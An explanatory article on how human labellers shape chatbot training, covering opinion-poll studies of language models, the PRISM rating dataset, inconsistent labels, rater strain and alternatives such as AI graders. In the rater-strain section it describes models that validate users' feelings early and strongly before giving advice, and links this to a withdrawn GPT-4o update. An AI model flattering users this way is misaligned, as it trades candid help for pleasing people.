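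Some biases were present before labellers were involved. The pretrained models expressed opinions closest to those of moderates, people on lower incomes, and Protestants and Catholics, perhaps because the models had all learned from similar internet text. All nine models also represented some groups poorly, including widowed people, people aged 65 or over and people who often attend religious services. Santurkar and colleagues note that OpenAI's labellers included almost nobody over 65. But models with no feedback training also represented older people poorly, so hiring older labellers might reduce the problem without removing its original cause.

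A poll is also an unusual way to question a chatbot. The feedback-trained models chose the option to refuse only 1 or 2 per cent of the time, although developers encourage such models not to take sides on contentious subjects. In a conversation, a model can set out several views or ask what the user wants to know, which a multiple-choice question does not allow. A strong lean in the poll could therefore shrink or disappear in ordinary use.

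Santurkar and colleagues leave this question open. They cite two studies that found a similar liberal lean using other kinds of test, which is some evidence that the effect isn't limited to Pew's questions. The nine models they tested date from early 2023 or before, so the scores don't necessarily apply to current chatbots.

It is also unclear what a good score would be. No model can match both Democrats and Republicans on guns, and one that matched the public perfectly would reproduce the public's prejudices. The researchers therefore asked developers to use the polls to find groups that a model misrepresents, rather than as a training target.

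### Ratings by people from 75 countries

A poll can show that a model's answers differ from a group's opinions, but people may not want a chatbot that shares their opinions. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked people what they wanted from a chatbot and then observed what they preferred in practice. The 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023.

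Participants first completed a survey about their background and what they wanted from a language model. The researchers then asked each participant to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to the participant, and two about something that people in her community disagreed on. Up to four models replied to the opening message. The participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", then continued with the model she had rated highest.

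The researchers did not define a good answer, whereas OpenAI had given its labellers detailed instructions, so PRISM's ratings depend more on participants' own standards. The researchers also told the models to reply in 50 words or fewer, to keep length from affecting the ratings. This removed the usual advantage of long answers but made the replies less like those people normally get from a chatbot.

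A slider records how strongly someone prefers an answer, which a choice between two answers does not. It could in principle reveal a minority with a strong need, like the low-income students who would benefit from information about grants. But two people with equally strong preferences may give ratings of 80 and 60, and placing a slider takes more thought than choosing the better answer. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their ratings noisier and harder to compare between people.

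Participants broadly agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of each between 86 and 89 on average on a scale from 0 to 100. They disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their values, which they rated at 54 on average, with a standard deviation of 26. Some people want a chatbot that shares their outlook and others don't care, which is a different disagreement from the one between liberals and conservatives.

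What participants said they wanted was only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for preferring a particular answer. The topic, the models or the design of the task may explain some of this. Even so, training a model on people's survey answers could produce a different result from training it on the same people's ratings of real conversations.

The researchers also sorted 70 per cent of the opening messages into 22 topics. People from some backgrounds raised certain topics more often than others did, but every topic included messages from people of many backgrounds. Asking people for something personal or controversial also changed what they discussed. A developer who needs data on disputed subjects can't rely on a varied group of labellers to raise them unprompted.

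PRISM covers many countries, but not always in depth. Kirk and colleagues recruited at least 300 people each from Britain and the United States, aiming for samples that matched census figures. Their 33 other national samples average at most about 27 people each. Even a random sample of 27 has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. All participants spoke English and took part through Prolific, an online research platform, and the full sample was disproportionately White, Western and educated. The British and American samples also differed somewhat from recent census figures.

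Wider participation was fairly cheap. The task took 70 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour, or about £10.50 per person. The total for 1,500 people comes to roughly £16,000, excluding the platform's fees and the researchers' time.

### Whether a label records a preference

PRISM's ratings are useful only if participants meant something stable by them. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this by looking for people who had rated the same or nearly the same thing twice. They had reason to expect inconsistency, because Philip Converse found in a 1964 study that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Other researchers have found that people choose differently when told a treatment has a 90 per cent survival rate than when told it has a 10 per cent death rate.

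PRISM reports 683 cases in which a participant rated two very similar exchanges. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of these cases, or 20 per cent. It also reports that the typical participant gave conflicting scores to more than half of their similar pairs. This figure is less reliable because there are fewer pairs than participants, so many individual rates probably rest on only one or two pairs.

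The researchers also examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. They found large differences in 36 per cent of cases, but most of these involved prompts with somewhat different meanings, which may deserve different scores. For prompts with the same meaning, 29 per cent of pairs of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17 per cent by more than 30. One person gave the maximum harm score to a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety controls and zero to a reworded version. The results for prompts with the same meaning come from only three pairs of prompts, so other wordings could produce quite different rates.

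Ghafouri and colleagues then tried to explain 44 cases in which PRISM participants had given different ratings to the same reply from the same model.

| Proposed explanation | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The labeller had no real preference | 25 | The same reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 |
| She made up her mind on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
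| The task confused her or she misread it | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt got 47 and 1 |
| She had a real but unsettled view | 1 | Agreement with a statement about insurrection got 63 and 85 |

The first two explanations are less distinct than they appear in the table. The researchers separated them largely by subject, assuming that people have no preferences about content such as a greeting. Their finding that missing preferences caused all the inconsistencies on generic content is therefore almost true by definition.

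Ratings may also depend on the alternatives shown. PRISM participants rated several replies side by side, so someone with stable preferences could score the same greeting higher beside a broken reply than beside a witty one.

The most important result in PluriHarms is that the less consistent half of the labellers gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. This is why removing the most inconsistent labellers changed the majority verdict for 18.6 per cent of prompts. If their errors had been random, removing them should have changed far fewer verdicts in one direction.

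Another possible explanation is that the scale ends at 100. A labeller who considers nearly everything dangerous may give two similar prompts 95 and 98, because there is little room for the scores to differ. One who finds them moderately harmful may give them 50 and 70. Removing inconsistent labellers would then favour people who use the top of the scale, whether or not their judgement was better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

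Labellers' demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in their consistency, so developers can't avoid the problem by hiring a certain type of person. The researchers instead propose that developers repeat a small share of items, reword others and change the order in which answers appear.

Showing labellers the same pair twice would also help to explain InstructGPT's 73 per cent agreement rate. If labellers disagreed because each made random mistakes on 16 per cent of pairs, a labeller would reverse her choice about 27 per cent of the time. If they disagreed because they had settled but different tastes, she would hardly ever reverse it. Repetition would not reveal that two labellers understood "helpful" differently, because each could apply her own meaning consistently, so developers would have to ask them what they thought the word meant.

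### Pay, strain and help from AI

Nineteen InstructGPT labellers answered an anonymous survey about their work, and their answers were mostly favourable. Seventeen said the pay was fair, 18 enjoyed the task and all 19 said the instructions were clear, although 6 found the task repetitive. However, the survey came from the company that paid them, and fewer than half of the team replied. Ouyang and colleagues did not publish the hourly rate, so readers can't compare the labellers' opinions about pay with what they earned.

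Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that working conditions could affect the labels. Earlier research had concentrated on who the labellers were. Sap and colleagues, for example, found that people's beliefs and identities influenced which language they marked as toxic. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that the same person may prefer different answers after weeks of distressing or stressful work.

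Suppose rested labellers prefer a candid answer to a soothing one 60 per cent of the time, but strained labellers only 30 per cent. If each group supplies half of the labels, the candid answer wins 45 per cent of comparisons. The reward model will therefore score the soothing answer higher, although rested labellers usually prefer the candid one. Doubling the number of labels from each group would make the 45 per cent estimate more precise but would not move it towards 60.

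Labellers at the same company may face the same deadlines and the same upsetting material, so their judgements could shift in the same direction, whereas errors from ordinary carelessness tend to cancel out. Agreement between labellers, the usual check on quality, might then fail to reveal the problem or even rise as it got worse.

This is still a hypothesis, and the paper does not measure such an effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who moderate content or label it for safety, and that less concerns those who rank chatbot answers. The same workers may do both jobs, in which case strain from one could affect the other. Preference datasets rarely record workload, breaks or what a labeller has recently seen, so outsiders cannot check this directly.

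The paper instead proposes auditing publicly available models for answers that validate a user's feelings early and strongly before offering any advice. Researchers couldn't infer the labellers' state from this style, because it could have other causes. Ratings from ordinary users, for example, may have contributed to it in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. A more convincing test would give the same comparisons to the same people at different points in their shifts, but only companies that employ labellers are well placed to do this.

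Labellers may also pass on another machine's judgement. OpenAI gave ChatGPT's trainers model-written suggestions, and InstructGPT's labellers sometimes used a translation service for prompts in languages they couldn't read. Kirk and colleagues discouraged PRISM participants from submitting text written by a language model, but this is hard to enforce. If many labellers consulted the same chatbot about which answer was better, they would agree more often, and the data would look more reliable while containing less human judgement.

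### Whose judgement replaces the labeller's

One alternative is to hire specialists. OpenAI generally told InstructGPT's labellers to skip comparisons that required knowledge they lacked. This prevented some bad labels but left the reward model with less information about difficult subjects. Doctors or lawyers could fill those gaps, and they should be harder to fool than the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiments, who missed factual errors in confidently written texts. On a question such as assisted dying, however, labels from a panel of doctors would reflect the values of one profession as well as its knowledge.

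Another approach is to ask the public what rules a model should follow. Kirk and colleagues did this on a small scale in PRISM, asking all 1,500 participants to write instructions for an AI model in their own words. The common themes were factuality, professionalism, humanness and harmlessness, which most companies would already endorse. Applying them is harder, for instance when one reader would consider a frank answer about religion factual and another would consider it harmful. Whoever interprets the rules in such cases takes over much of the labeller's role.

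PRISM participants' stated wishes were only weakly related to their later choices, which is a further problem for written rules. People might approve a specification and then dislike the answers of a model trained to follow it. A developer could test for this by showing the same people answers from models trained under different versions of the rules.

AI graders replace the labeller with a model that has learned from people, so its scores may still reflect earlier labellers' preferences. Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies with a weaker and a stronger grader and found that the grader's quality made a large difference. But their rubrics had fairly definite criteria, and a grader that can tell whether an answer mentions a symptom isn't necessarily a good judge of what is fair or offensive.

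A grader can be made to score the same text identically every time, unlike the labeller who rated one greeting 10, 50 and 100, but consistency alone doesn't make its judgement right. Text-davinci-003 was extremely consistent about Joe Biden, and so failed to represent a public divided over him. Ghafouri and colleagues extend their criticism to AI graders, which they say also depend on the assumption that a human rating measures something stable.

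Developers might also ask a model to imitate the groups that are missing from their workforce. Santurkar and colleagues tested this with 500 contentious poll questions and 22 groups, including Republicans, Asian Americans and Jewish Americans. They described the group to the model in three different ways and, for each question, counted only the description that worked best. Most models moved a little closer to the group they were imitating, by about the same amount for every group, so the groups that a model had represented worst generally remained the worst represented. Newer models may be better at this, but a developer would need real answers from each group to find out, and those answers are hardest to get from the groups that labelling companies seldom recruit.
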